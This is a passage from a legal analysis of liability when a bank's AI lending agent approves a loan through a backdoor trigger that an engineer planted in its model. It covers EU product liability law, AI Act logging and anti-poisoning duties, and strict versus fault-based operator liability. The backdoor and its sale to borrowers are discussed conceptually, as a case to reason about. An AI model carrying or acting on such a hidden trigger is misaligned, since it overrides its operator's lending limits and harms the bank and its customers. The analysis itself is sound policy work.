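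A manufacturer can escape liability if the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence seems to cover a backdoor that no efficient test can find. But the claimant might identify a different defect that could easily have been discovered, such as a product design that let one hidden command override every safety limit.

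The directive wouldn't cover the disputed loan. It lets people claim compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not for purely financial losses, and companies such as the bank can't claim under it.

The EU AI Act imposes duties before anything goes wrong. It classifies systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, so the bank's agent would be covered if the bank lent to people in the EU. Article 12 requires such systems to allow automatic logging. Article 15 requires them to resist attacks and, where appropriate, to have measures against poisoned training data and tampered pretrained components. After a postponement, these duties apply to the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products such as machinery and medical devices from 2 August 2028.

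Neither Article 12 nor Article 15 determines who pays for the loan. Zhao points out that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, and treats legal responsibility as a separate question that can't be answered from records alone. Operators generally have to keep the logs for at least six months, which may be too short for a dispute like this one. Article 15 requires measures against poisoning but doesn't require them to succeed, so a poisoned model doesn't prove a breach. But if the startup had taken no measures, the bank would have a much better case against it.

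### Whether the operator should always pay

The main argument for strictly assigning an agent's acts to its operator is that someone always answers for them. The borrower doesn't have to find an anonymous engineer or investigate a model that only the bank can inspect. The operator also chose to automate the decision and can spread the cost of rare disasters over many customers.

Strict assignment of responsibility also gives the bank a reason to take care. Suppose tampered approvals cause losses of 400,000 dollars a year, and a separate signing program with fixed lending limits would prevent three-quarters of them for 50,000 dollars a year. The program saves the bank 300,000 dollars if the bank bears all the losses, but only 30,000 dollars, less than the program's price, if the bank can disown 90% of them. In this example, the bank has an incentive to buy the program as long as it bears more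 than a sixth of the losses, so partial liability can also encourage care.

Strict assignment may unfairly make an operator pay for tampering that it couldn't have detected. But an operator can also take care by limiting what the system can do. The signing program would refuse a loan to an applicant with a credit score of 480 even if nobody ever found the backdoor. The objection is stronger when a small shop uses an agent it can't configure, or when the act falls within every reasonable limit. In those cases, strict assignment works more like compulsory insurance than like an incentive to take care.

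A rule that makes the bank pay for whatever its agent signs may also leave the engineer who planted the backdoor unpunished. Once the bank has honoured the loan, the borrower has no reason to look for the engineer. If the loan costs the bank 6,000 dollars and an investigation costs 100,000, the bank has little reason either. It would have to recover the full loss on about 17 such loans to cover the investigation. An engineer who keeps the losses small and spreads them over many banks could stay below that threshold at each one. A rival who wants to hurt the bank would even benefit from the rule.

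Holding operators liable only when they were careless would spare the blameless ones. But the borrower would then have to prove carelessness inside the bank's systems, which is close to the position of the sub-postmasters. A court could instead presume carelessness unless the operator can disprove it from its records. This would protect careful banks and give every bank a reason to keep good records, although a careful bank could still be held liable if an attacker had destroyed its records.

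Strict assignment is easier to defend for debts than for punishment. A court can make a bank honour a contract without deciding that the bank did anything wrong, but convicting a person requires a finding of wrongdoing. In the Post Office cases, courts wrongly convicted people after treating a computer's output as proof of what they had done.

### Who bears the loss on the disputed loan

If the borrower is innocent, the bank should honour the loan, and under the model law's rule it would have to. This costs the bank much less than 40,000 dollars, because the borrower still has to repay. If there is a 30% chance of default and a default would lose the bank 20,000 dollars, the expected loss is 6,000 dollars before interest. A borrower who had already spent the money could suffer far more from having to return it at once.

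If the borrower bought the trigger, the bank should be able to cancel the loan and demand the money back. To show that the borrower did, the bank would have to rely on evidence such as payments, messages and earlier applications, because the signature proves nothing about the borrower's honesty and the misspelling alone shouldn't be enough.

The bank can then claim against the startup under their contract if a hash recorded at delivery shows that the backdoor was already in the file. It doesn't need to know which engineer planted it. The startup may still have to pay for a backdoor that came with the public model if it promised a model free of tampering, and it may then have nobody to pursue except an anonymous account. If nobody recorded a hash, the startup can say that the bank's own staff edited the model later.

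The contract may also cap the startup's liability. If the engineer sold the trigger to ten borrowers and each cost the bank 6,000 dollars, the bank has lost 60,000 dollars. With a cap of 20,000 dollars, it can recover a third of that from the startup and must get the rest from the engineer or bear it itself.
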